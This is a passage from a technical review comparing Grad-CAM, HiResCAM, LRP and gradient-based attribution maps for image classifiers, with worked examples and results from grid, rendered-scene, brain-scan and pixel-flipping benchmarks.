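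If the gradient is the same at every location, averaging it changes nothing and the two maps are identical. This happens when only average pooling and one linear layer follow the layer, as in the standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

The 2 × 2 example from the account of Grad-CAM has this form, with feature maps A₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and A₂ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and a class score of 1.5. Multiplying each activation by its gradient (0.5 in A₁ and −0.25 in A₂) and adding the two channels gives [[1, −0.25], [−0.25, 1]], the same as Grad-CAM's signed map. LRP-0 also produces this map. It divides each contribution by the sum of all the contributions and multiplies the result by the class score. The four non-zero contributions are 1, 1, −0.25 and −0.25, and their sum equals the score of 1.5, so each relevance value is equal to the original contribution.

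Other LRP rules can differ from Grad-CAM even at the same layer. The z⁺ rule drops negative contributions before summing over the feature channels, while Grad-CAM sums first and then drops negative totals. If two channels contribute 3 and −2 at a location, z⁺ uses 3 and Grad-CAM uses the sum, 1. If they contribute 3 and −5 at another location, Grad-CAM sets it to zero, but z⁺ gives it the same relevance as the first.

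### When the gradient varies between locations

If the two feature maps stay the same but the class score becomes 2 × the top left value of A₁, the score is 4. The gradient for A₁ is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], and the gradient for A₂ is zero everywhere. Gradient × activation gives [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Grad-CAM averages the gradient for A₁ to 0.5 and multiplies all of A₁ by that average, which gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

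Grad-CAM has marked the bottom right location, which can't affect the score. Its map is the same as for the previous network, where the bottom right location mattered as much as the top left. Because Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel, it can't distinguish a network that uses a feature everywhere from one that uses it in only one place.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM avoids this problem in networks that end in one fully connected layer. In these networks, the gradient at each location is the layer's weight for that location, so each map value is the location's exact contribution to the score, and the values add up to the score minus the bias. They don't claim this guarantee for networks with more layers on top. There, the map still can't mark a location that has no influence on the score, because the gradient is zero, but it can miss locations that matter. For example, suppose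 a score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and the activation a is 2. The ReLU is inactive, so the gradient is zero, and both LRP-0 and gradient × activation assign no credit to the activation. Yet reducing a to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT partly because of such cases.

Draelos and Carin tested how much the averaging matters on photographs by training variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the average pooling at the end. They measured the distance between each map and the exact contributions of the locations. On the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM's class averages ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because its formula defines the exact contributions in these networks. Grad-CAM's distances therefore measure how far it departs from HiResCAM.

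Grad-CAM still overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. The average overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with objects is the wrong test of an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks. They're right that a high overlap doesn't make a map correct. The gap is small, but someone who wants rough object outlines from a classifier might reasonably prefer Grad-CAM.

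Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran a more direct test in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a version of VGG-16 whose first fully connected layer ignores the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the final feature maps. Because each cell in those maps depends on a wide area of the image, only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, can't influence the output. The network still placed the right class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time. Grad-CAM and most of the related methods they tested gave positive values in this unused region. According to the paper, HiResCAM is the only one of these methods that doesn't use a single weight for each whole feature map.

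They also prove that Grad-CAM can be expected to mark unused regions in an untrained network with more than 20 feature channels. This is less convincing evidence than the trained network, because the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The signed map therefore averages to zero, and the expected value after the ReLU is positive only because the ReLU removes negative values.

### Photographs in a grid

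Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, compared methods at the same layers on a larger scale. Their main networks were VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, and ResNet152. They joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class in the grid, a good map should put its positive values on the matching photograph. The score in this test, called the Grid Pointing Game or GridPG, is

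L = positive attribution inside the right photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

Each method produced 2,000 maps per setting from 500 grids, at three depths: the image, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. A method that stops at a hidden layer explains only the layers above it and treats the layers below as fixed preprocessing. A map with the same value everywhere scores 0.25.

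According to the supplement, they summed all attributions over the channels before scoring. These are the red, green and blue channels at the image and the feature channels at hidden layers. (For plain gradients and guided backpropagation, they used absolute values.) The formula then drops the negative totals. For gradient × activation at the final convolutional layer, this amounts to scoring a HiResCAM map.

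When applied at the input image, gradient × input did little better than chance on GridPG, with positive values almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the final convolutional layer, it located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did. Rao and colleagues conclude that the apparent gap between some methods disappears when the methods are applied at the same layer.

This agreement was inevitable on ResNet152, because average pooling and a linear layer follow the final convolutional layer. Grad-CAM and gradient × activation therefore give the same map there, apart from details such as whether the zeroing comes before or after enlarging. VGG19 is more informative because max pooling and several fully connected layers follow its final convolutional layer. But the grid may have brought the methods closer together there too. The joined image is twice as wide and high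 as usual, so the fully connected layers slide across it in 64 positions. A location at the centre falls within 49 of these positions, and one in the corner falls within only one. Averaging over these positions probably evens out some of the gradient differences that separate the two methods in ordinary use.

Grad-CAM did badly at earlier layers. On VGG19, its typical score at the image was below 0.25. This is because Grad-CAM averages the gradient into a single weight per channel. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that most of the class information in early layers lies in where the gradient is large, and averaging removes it. At the image, Grad-CAM has only three weights, so its map is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue channels. Keeping the three products separate would in principle give colour values, but each colour would have the same weight in every part of the picture.

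The usual LRP configuration scored well at all three depths. It used LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layers, z⁺ in the convolutional layers and the box rule at the pixels. The pattern was broadly the same in five more networks. Gradient × activation improved steadily towards the final layer, Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to it, and LRP scored well throughout.

### Cutting the connections

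A low GridPG score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. In a grid with two breeds of dog, the network may use the fur of one dog as evidence for the other breed. Rao and colleagues removed this possibility in a second test, called DiFull. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own copy of the classification layers, so that only one photograph could influence each score. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to see whether a method would mark both.

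At the final convolutional layer, Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than on GridPG because it marked both photographs, although only one of them could affect the score. The example with the score 2 × the top left value is a small version of DiFull. Grad-CAM's map [[1, 0], [0, 1]] would score 0.5 on it, while gradient × activation would score 1.

Gradient × input and LRP scored nearly perfectly on DiFull at every depth. This result is almost guaranteed for gradient × input, because the gradient is zero wherever the connections are missing. Even a map that covered the right photograph evenly would get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore treat passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

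Grad-CAM's failure doesn't arise at the final convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet, because the average pooling treats all locations alike. It matters more in networks with fully connected layers, especially if every training image has the same layout and the network learns to use a feature in only one part of it. For example, Draelos and Carin show medical scans where Grad-CAM highlights the heart or the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

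### Why LRP scored well at the pixels

The z⁺ rule never changes the sign of the relevance it passes down, and the score counts only positive values. Rao and colleagues think this combination largely explains LRP's success.

Suppose the relevance at the final convolutional layer is 3 in the left half of an image and −2 in the right half, and that the class belongs to the left half. The z⁺ rule might split the 3 into 2 and 1 at the pixels, and the −2 into −1.5 and −0.5. All the positive relevance is still on the left, so the score is 1. LRP-0 might split the 3 into 5 and −2, and the −2 into 4 and −6. Each half has the same total as before, but the score falls to 5/9, or 0.56, because only positive relevance counts and the −6 on the right therefore doesn't offset the 4.

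To test the role of negative contributions, Rao and colleagues switched the convolutional layers to LRP-γ, with γ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25. They also tested the limiting case, z⁺, which counts only positive contributions. On both networks, the maps located the photographs poorly for values up to 0.01, particularly at the pixels. From 0.1 upwards, the maps located them well at all three depths.

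LRP's good score at the pixels therefore comes mostly from the final convolutional layer. The fully connected layers determine which regions count for the class and which against it, and z⁺ propagates this assignment to the pixels. On ResNet152, the LRP map at the final convolutional layer is nearly the same as Grad-CAM's signed map, apart from the effect of ε. LRP then adds finer detail within each region, but it does so by ignoring the negative contributions in the convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues regard making better use of those contributions as an open problem.

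### Blurring a pixel map

If the positive and negative values at neighbouring pixels mostly cancel, adding them locally should recover the clearer picture from the final layer. In the example, the LRP-0 values 5 and −2 add to 3, and 4 and −6 add to −2, so the two sums total the score of 1. Rao and colleagues did something similar by applying a Gaussian blur to maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients. The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values.

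On VGG19, the blur made both methods much better at locating the right photograph. With the widest blur, integrated gradients at the image beat Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same examples as Grad-CAM. The following rank correlations compare each method's GridPG scores with those of Grad-CAM, for different widths of the blur in pixels:

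| Method at the image | Network | No blur | 33 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

(The supplement's text gives 0.34 and 0.80, apparently for the same comparison as the 0.30 and 0.78 in the first row.) Correlated scores are weaker evidence of agreement than correlated maps, because two methods could mark different parts of the same photograph and still have identical scores. However, the example maps that Rao and colleagues print do look alike.

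A 129-pixel-wide blur removes almost all pixel-level detail from a 448 × 448 image. The improvement therefore suggests that a pixel map can contain much the same coarse information as Grad-CAM, hidden by fine positive and negative variation that the blur removes, but it gives no reason to trust that fine variation.

For gradient × input on ResNet152, the blur hardly helped. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which VGG19 lacks. Batch normalisation centres the next layer's inputs around zero, so an input's sign is no longer a good indicator of whether the feature was present, and the biases carry more of the evidence. When they repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, wider blurs again brought no systematic improvement. Moving the zero of the pixel values caused the same problem at the input layer, where LRP-0 also transferred relevance to a bias.

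### The same function with different relevance

Grad-CAM and gradient × activation depend only on the activations at the chosen layer and on how the class score changes with them, so both maps stay the same if the layers above are replaced by others that compute the same function. LRP-0 maps also stay the same if every layer uses the rule and every bias receives its share of the relevance, because the result then equals gradient × activation, but z⁺ maps can change.

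Rao and colleagues demonstrate this on the VGG19 network in DiFull. They insert a linear layer between the final feature maps and the first classification layer. Most of its neurons copy the values that the classification layer already used. Two extra neurons add up all the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The classification layer adds these two values, so they cancel and the network's output is unchanged for every image.

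In a small example, a neuron receives contributions of 2 and −0.5, and its value and relevance are both 1.5. Adding the two new neurons, which contribute 48 and −48, leaves the value at 1.5. The z⁺ rule uses only the positive contributions, 2 and 48, so it sends 96% of the relevance to the new positive neuron and from there to the disconnected photographs. LRP-0 assigns relevance of 48 and −48 to the two new neurons, which cancels when they pass it to the same activations below, so the disconnected photographs receive none.

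In the real test, nearly all the relevance moved to photographs that had no influence on the score, so LRP's near-perfect result on DiFull depended on how Rao and colleagues had implemented the network. Conservation and a good GridPG score therefore don't guarantee that a marked pixel affected the output. Nobody would build such a layer by accident, though, and the test doesn't show that z⁺ maps of ordinary networks are wrong.

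Batch normalisation causes a milder form of the same problem in commonly used networks. The remedy is to merge it into a neighbouring layer. Pahde explains that this is simple in VGG and ResNet, where the normalisation directly follows a convolution. It is harder in DenseNet, where a ReLU stands between the normalisation and the next convolution, so one must first swap the normalisation and the ReLU, and give the ReLU a different threshold for each feature channel. Pahde found that merging generally improved the maps, but the size of the improvement depended on which aspect of quality the test measured.

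## What do tests against known object positions show?

In a computer-rendered scene, the exact pixels of the relevant object are known, so researchers can measure how much of a map lies on them. On one such benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, LRP scored 0.85 out of 1 and Grad-CAM scored 0.09. LRP's lead is convincing, but much of the gap comes from small objects and the way the benchmark merges colour channels. In some other tests with known object positions, Grad-CAM does as well as LRP or better.

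### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI on CLEVR, an existing set of rendered scenes with questions about them. Each of their 10,000 new images shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, often partly hiding one another. The solids come in three shapes, two sizes, eight colours and two materials. The dataset includes 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object. A typical one is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, in a scene with exactly one such sphere.

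A second render of every scene, with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object, gives exact outlines. The pixels of the object in question form the mask, the region where the map's values should lie.

They chose question answering over ordinary classification because the same image needs a different map for each question. A photograph classifier detects much the same features whichever class is being explained, so similar maps for two classes aren't necessarily a mistake.

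The tested network is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers turn the 128 × 128 image into a small grid of feature values. The network adds a numerical code for the question to each pair of grid locations and runs every pair through the same four fully connected layers. It sums the results over all pairs, and three more layers turn the sum into scores for 28 possible answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

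Arras and colleagues scored only the maps for correct answers, and one of their examples shows why. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and every method's map missed the ball and scored 0. The network had apparently used a small brown cylinder instead, so the maps may have correctly shown what it relied on.

### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

The benchmark uses two scores, both of which require a heatmap without negative values:

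mass accuracy = sum of the values inside the mask / sum of all values

rank accuracy = number of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the mask / K

Here K is the number of pixels in the mask. Mass accuracy is the same kind of ratio as the share µ that Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed, but it uses an exact outline instead of a box. A few very high values outside the mask can lower it sharply. Rank accuracy depends only on how the pixels rank by value, so these outliers affect it much less.

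For comparison, a map with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy of about 0.03, because the average mask has 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels. A map that covers all the objects evenly and leaves out the background scores about 0.16.

For each method, Arras and colleagues tried several variants and ten ways of pooling the colour channels, and reported the best combination. These are some of the average scores on the simple questions, for all targets and for targets of more than 1,000 pixels:

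| Method | Mass, all | Mass, large | Rank, all | Rank, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

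LRP did more than separate objects from the grey background, which alone would have given a mass accuracy of about 0.16. Grad-CAM did only slightly better than an even map. Its median rank accuracy was 0.01, so for half of the questions almost none of its highest-ranked pixels lay on the target.

A weaker test counts values on any object in the scene as correct. LRP's mass accuracy then rises to 0.96 and Grad-CAM's to 0.32. Most of Grad-CAM's mass therefore lies on the background, which carries no information about the answer.

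### Why Grad-CAM scored so low

Arras and colleagues blame the averaging step, which they say leaves the gradient information "diluted". Because each channel has a single weight, a channel that responds to metal gets the same weight at every metal object in the scene, even if the question is about one metal sphere.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the averaging from that of the coarse grid. The ten methods don't include gradient × activation at the final convolutional layer, which would have the same grid without the averaging.

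Arras and colleagues also checked their assumption that the evidence lies on the target. An object's colour is visible only on the object itself, so they repeated the test with colour questions alone. The scores hardly changed. LRP scored 0.87 for mass and 0.73 for rank, while Grad-CAM scored 0.09 and 0.16. The researchers conclude that the network mainly uses the target, whatever the type of question.

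That seems reasonable, although the check relies on the methods that the benchmark is meant to evaluate. Even for a colour question, the network must first identify the object the question refers to, which may involve comparing it with other objects. If so, some relevance on those other objects could be correct.

They also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape, and that they don't know whether any method could reach a score of 1. The scores also depend on the network's confidence. For answers with a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90, while Grad-CAM's rose only to 0.10.

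### How much of the gap comes from the set-up?

Arras and colleagues don't measure how much pooling and resolution contributed to the gap. The calculations below use the settings in their appendices and are not results from their experiments.

LRP scored highest on mass accuracy with squared-norm pooling, which gives large values extra weight. Grad-CAM has no colour values to merge, so its map stayed as it was. Suppose a map has 10 pixels inside the mask with the value 6 and 40 pixels outside it with the value 1. The mass accuracy is 60/100 = 0.60. After squaring, the values are 36 and 1, and the mass accuracy is 360/400 = 0.90. The order of the pixels does not change, so the rank accuracy is 1 both times.

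The tables give each method's score only with its best pooling, so they don't show how much that pooling helped LRP. The gradient methods had the same advantage, and the best variants of some of them also squared the gradients.

Squaring wouldn't necessarily have improved Grad-CAM's mass accuracy, because it helps only when the highest values are inside the mask. If 10 pixels inside the mask have the value 2 and 10 outside have the value 3, squaring lowers the mass accuracy from 0.40 to 0.31. Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy suggests that its highest values were often outside the mask.

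The coarse grid is a more serious handicap. Each of the four convolutional layers moves its 3 × 3 window two positions at a time without padding, so the grid shrinks from 128 locations per side to 63, 31, 15 and then 7. One cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers about 334 pixels of the image. About half of the questions concern small objects, whose masks average 189 pixels, little more than half a cell.

For a square object of 189 pixels, the highest mass accuracy that any non-negative 7 × 7 map could reach, as calculated, is between about 0.14 and 0.37, depending on where the object falls relative to the grid. The best map has a single non-zero cell over the object, and bilinear enlargement turns this cell into a blob much wider than the object. Grad-CAM therefore could not have come near LRP's average on these targets, even with the best possible map.

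Enlarging the map can also shift it. Without padding, neighbouring cells correspond to image windows centred 16 pixels apart, but stretching the grid over the whole image places the cells about 18 pixels apart. This moves the outermost cells six or seven pixels towards the edge, about half the width of a small target (about 14 pixels).

Resolution can't explain Grad-CAM's low score on large targets, though. The same calculation for a square of 1,000 pixels gives a best possible score between about 0.64 and 0.96, but Grad-CAM scored 0.29 on targets above that size. It must have put much of its map's weight on the wrong cells.

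Rank accuracy is the fairer of the two scores here because it is far less sensitive to how strongly a map stands out from its surroundings, and a coarse blob can score well if its peak is in the right place. LRP still scores higher, at 0.72 against Grad-CAM's 0.17 over all targets. On large targets the gap narrows to 0.73 against 0.55, and Grad-CAM is level with plain gradients and slightly ahead of gradient × input.

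### Tuning on the benchmark

Arras and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the same simple questions they used to score it, so these scores show what each method can do at its best. Someone with an ordinary photograph has no masks and can't tune a method this way. With so many questions, lucky choices of settings are unlikely to have raised the scores much.

A method's settings can make a large difference to its score. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with the average colour as its reference image, but only 0.27 with the black one its inventors used. LRP could be run with many combinations of rules, whereas the only choice for Grad-CAM was which step of the last convolutional block to use.

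LRP did best with the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer and the box rule at the pixels. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower scores, using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer did very badly. The setting with LRP-ε in all fully connected layers is close to the composite that did well in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' tests on photographs, so the best rules for one network may be a poor choice for another.

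Arras and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned on the simple questions and tested both methods on a second set of 100,000 more complex questions. These may involve several objects, such as a question about the large cube behind the brown cylinder. With the narrowest masks, which contain only objects that the question singles out, LRP scored 0.82 for mass and 0.64 for rank, while Grad-CAM scored 0.15 and 0.22. The images and the network were the same as before, so this shows only that the tuned settings carry over to new questions.

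Grad-CAM's averages leave out the maps that were zero everywhere. They would have been lower if these maps, which locate nothing, had been scored as 0.

### Pointing and overlap on photographs

Tests on photographs often use cruder measures. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on the object. Overlap tests take the pixels above some threshold and divide the area they share with the object's box or outline by the combined area of the two.

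The pointing game suits smooth maps because it checks only the map's highest point, which in a detailed map can be one stray pixel. The peak of a Grad-CAM map comes from a whole grid cell, so isolated outliers matter less. The game is also easy on these photographs because the object is often large and near the middle. Arras and colleagues note that pointing at the centre of every image already does well.

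Overlap is higher for maps that fill the object. If a network recognises a 100-pixel bird by its 20-pixel head, a map that marks exactly the head has an overlap of 20/100 = 0.20. A solid patch of 144 pixels that covers the whole bird and some sky has an overlap of 100/144 = 0.69, although most of the patch has nothing to do with the decision. Mass accuracy reverses the order, with 1 for the head map and 0.69 for the patch. When a box is used instead of an outline, the advantage of filled maps in overlap is even larger, because the box includes background in its corners.

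Arras and colleagues say that neither of their scores requires a map to match the whole object. This is true of mass accuracy but only partly true of rank accuracy. In the bird example, K is 100, so rank accuracy also depends on the 80 pixels ranked just below those on the head. If these are faint noise scattered over the image, rank accuracy is not much above 0.20, even though the highest-ranked pixels are on the right evidence.

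A coarse map loses its advantage when its grid has too few cells for the image. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CLEVR-XAI images to decide whether each contained more metal or rubber objects. Grad-CAM's grid was only 2 × 2, and it scored 0.002 in the pointing game, compared with 0.158 for random maps. The masks included all objects and covered about 16% of the image.

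Grad-CAM probably did so much worse than chance because the highest point of an enlarged 2 × 2 map always lies towards one of the four corners, where these scenes rarely have an object. On the overlap measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.129, almost the same as the random maps' 0.130. Katakam's result is therefore weak evidence about how Grad-CAM performs on images of normal size.

### Evidence outside the object

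All these measures assume that the network's evidence lies on the object, which may not hold for photographs. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass, a faithful map has to mark the grass, which lowers its score.

A low score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the network used something other than the object. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), two versions of a network classified scans of pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases, and its mass accuracy was below 6%. The paper says that its results don't establish whether features outside the tumour contributed.

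Some studies define explanation quality in a way that doesn't test whether a map shows what the network relies on. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines it as agreement with a region marked by an expert, and uses rank accuracy as one of its measures. This agreement is a legitimate thing to measure, but even a perfectly accurate map will score low if the network relies on the wrong region.

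### Photographs in a mosaic

Tests on mosaics of photographs need a weaker assumption, that evidence for a class should be more common in photographs of that class than in others. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) joined four photographs into a 448 × 448 image, two showing the class in question and two showing other classes. Their Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two matching photographs, so an even map scores 0.5. Rao and colleagues used similar grid tests, but with only one matching photograph.

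They tested three networks on four collections: cats and dogs, museum artworks (MAMe), indoor scenes (MIT67) and ImageNet. Grad-CAM used the final convolutional layer. LRP used the box rule at the pixels, z⁺ in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the fully connected ones. Their average Focus scores were:

| Collection | AlexNet, Grad-CAM | AlexNet, LRP | VGG-16, Grad-CAM | VGG-16, LRP | ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | ResNet-18, LRP |
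|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| MAMe | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.856 | 0.783 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| MIT67 | 0.813 | 0.686 | 0.823 | 0.603 | 0.925 | 0.916 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 | 0.735 | 0.843 | 0.791 | 0.879 | 0.881 |

Grad-CAM scored highest of the six methods in 8 of the 12 settings, LRP in 3, and LIME in 1. LIME estimates the importance of image patches from altered copies of the image.

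The tests' different requirements help explain the contrast with CLEVR-XAI. Here, a map only has to pick out the matching photographs, which Grad-CAM does well. Each matching photograph covers dozens of cells in Grad-CAM's grid, so the grid's coarseness barely affects the score, and the map can spread over the photograph's background without losing points. CLEVR-XAI also requires the map to fit closely around one object, which may be smaller than a cell.

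On ResNet-18, the two methods differ by less than 0.01 in every collection. This is expected because they nearly coincide at the final convolutional layer of a ResNet, and z⁺ keeps the signs from there down to the pixels. The large gaps occur on AlexNet and VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers.

Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude instead that LRP is excellent for very accurate networks and less reliable for weaker ones. Their figures don't fit this well. LRP scored 0.881 on ResNet-18, which classified only 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but 0.603 on VGG-16, which classified 69% of the indoor scenes correctly. The type of network seems to affect LRP's score more than the network's accuracy does.

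Focus scores can also be low when the map is accurate. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" marked the round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers, and the score fell to 0.49. The network may have responded to the patch as if it were an eye-spot. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to find misleading patterns that a network has learned, which assumes that the map is right and the error is the network's.

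### Brain scans with a known source

Researchers can also design the prediction task so that a network has to use a particular region. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, using about 45,000 brain scans. Their networks predicted measurements such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Such volumes normally vary with head size, age and other factors, so a network could estimate them from other parts of the brain. To prevent this, the researchers first removed the part of each measurement that they could predict from other brain measurements.

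They then blanked out the region and trained new networks on the altered scans. For the caudate nucleus, the share of variance the network explained fell from 0.88 to 0.03, because the rest of the scan contained almost no information useful for the prediction.

Neither Grad-CAM nor LRP did well. Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often missed the region. LRP marked areas far beyond it in all four composite configurations the team tried. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was the most accurate. When Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet photographs with object outlines, LRP and Grad-CAM had high mass accuracy and SmoothGrad did worse.

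They suspect that the usual LRP rules suit photographs but not brain scans. The z⁺ and α2β1 rules may draw relevance towards sharp edges, such as the borders of the fluid-filled ventricles. Both rules also play down negative contributions, which may help outline an object but can distort the explanation of a predicted volume. Gradient × input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, did well on the scans, so the fault may lie with these rules and not with relevance propagation itself.

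However, some of LRP's apparent false positives may be correct. The networks had to predict a corrected volume, which is the region's volume relative to what the rest of the brain would suggest. If the correction subtracts an amount that depends on overall brain size, a network needs the region to measure its volume and the rest of the brain to work out how much to subtract. Blanking out the region still destroys the prediction, because the correction removes the link that would let the rest of the brain predict the volume on its own. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that relevance outside the region could reflect such context, but argue that for medical purposes a method should prioritise the region itself.

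## What happens in tests that alter the image or the network?

Researchers can test a map without knowing where the object is. They can change the pixels ranked highest in the map and measure how far the class score falls, or replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and check whether the map changes. LRP tends to beat Grad-CAM when researchers replace single pixels with a flat colour, and Grad-CAM tends to look better when they randomise the weights. Both results depend a good deal on how the researchers handled negative values before the test.

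### Deleting and inserting pixels

Pixel flipping ranks the pixels by their heatmap value, replaces the top few with a neutral colour, runs the altered image through the network and records the class score. It then replaces the next few as well, and so on. A good map makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. The deletion test is much the same, but usually records the class probability instead of the score.

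Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here, a larger area under the score curve is better. If both tests use the same filler, an insertion run produces the same images as a deletion run that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, but in reverse order.

Replacing a pixel changes its red, green and blue values together, so the test needs one value per location. Grad-CAM already provides one, but LRP's three channel values must first be combined, and the method of combining them affects which pixels are replaced first. Summing the channels ranks a pixel with relevance (1, 1, 1) above one with (3, −3, 0), while the Euclidean norm ranks the second pixel higher. For LRP-0 in a linear network, the sum equals the drop in the score when the pixel is replaced with black, so ranking by the norm would first replace the pixel that has no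 effect on the score. This equality is not guaranteed in deep networks.

Taking absolute values can distort the result more. Suppose a linear network without a bias gives a score of 2 to an image of four pixels, A to D, whose channel sums are 4, 3, −6 and 1. The filler is black, and the area is the average height of the curve.

| Order | Deletion scores | Area | Insertion scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
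| Signed: A, B, D, C | 2, −2, −5, −6, 0 | −3 | 0, 4, 7, 8, 2 | 5 |
| Absolute: C, A, B, D | 2, 8, 4, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 0, −6, −2, 1, 2 | −1.5 |

The attributions are perfectly correct in both rows. But the absolute values move C, the strongest evidence against the class, to the front, and deleting it raises the score from 2 to 8. If Grad-CAM's map for the same image is 4, 3, 0 and 1, its order is A, B, D, C with or without absolute values, because its ReLU has already removed the negative value. (A Grad-CAM map that keeps its negative values would have the same problem as LRP.)

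### Filler, patch size and unnatural images

The filler colour is itself a reference. In a linear network, replacing a pixel's colour values x with m lowers the score by the sum of w · (x − m) over the three channels. The earlier dark yellow pixel has colour values (0.6, 0.6, 0) and weights (5, −5, 0). Replacing it with black left the score unchanged, but replacing it with an average colour of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) raises the score by 1. A map of contributions relative to black may therefore be accurate for that reference and still do badly in a test that fills with the average colour.

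The altered images also look unlike the training images, which may itself lower the network's score. ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses this by training a new network on the altered images. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different network from the one the map explained. Sixt and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both do worse than a random ranking under ROAR. The retrained network can also identify the class from the shape of the removed region.

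A gentler option is to replace patches with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) did this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Blurring removes texture but mostly keeps colour. This makes the altered images less odd, but it also makes the test a poor one for a network that recognises something by its colour.

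### LRP and Grad-CAM on the same photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports results for Grad-CAM and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. Both methods serve as baselines for the paper's new attribution rules, which it derives by treating the backward pass as a two-player game.

At each step, its pixel-flipping test replaces 1,568 of the 150,528 input values (about 523 pixels in all three colours) with the image's mean. The score in the table is the average class score over roughly the first fifth of this process. A second test removes patches of 39 × 39 pixels until none is left. Lower scores are better in both tests. The localisation columns give the share of attribution inside the outline and the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it.

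| Network | Method | Share inside | Top 1,000 inside | Pixel flipping | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | LRP-ε | 0.613 | 0.745 | 8.61 | 5.685 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-γ | 0.601 | 0.704 | 10.07 | 5.010 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.557 | 0.821 | 12.47 | 5.640 |
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 0.522 | 0.688 | 10.96 | 6.470 |
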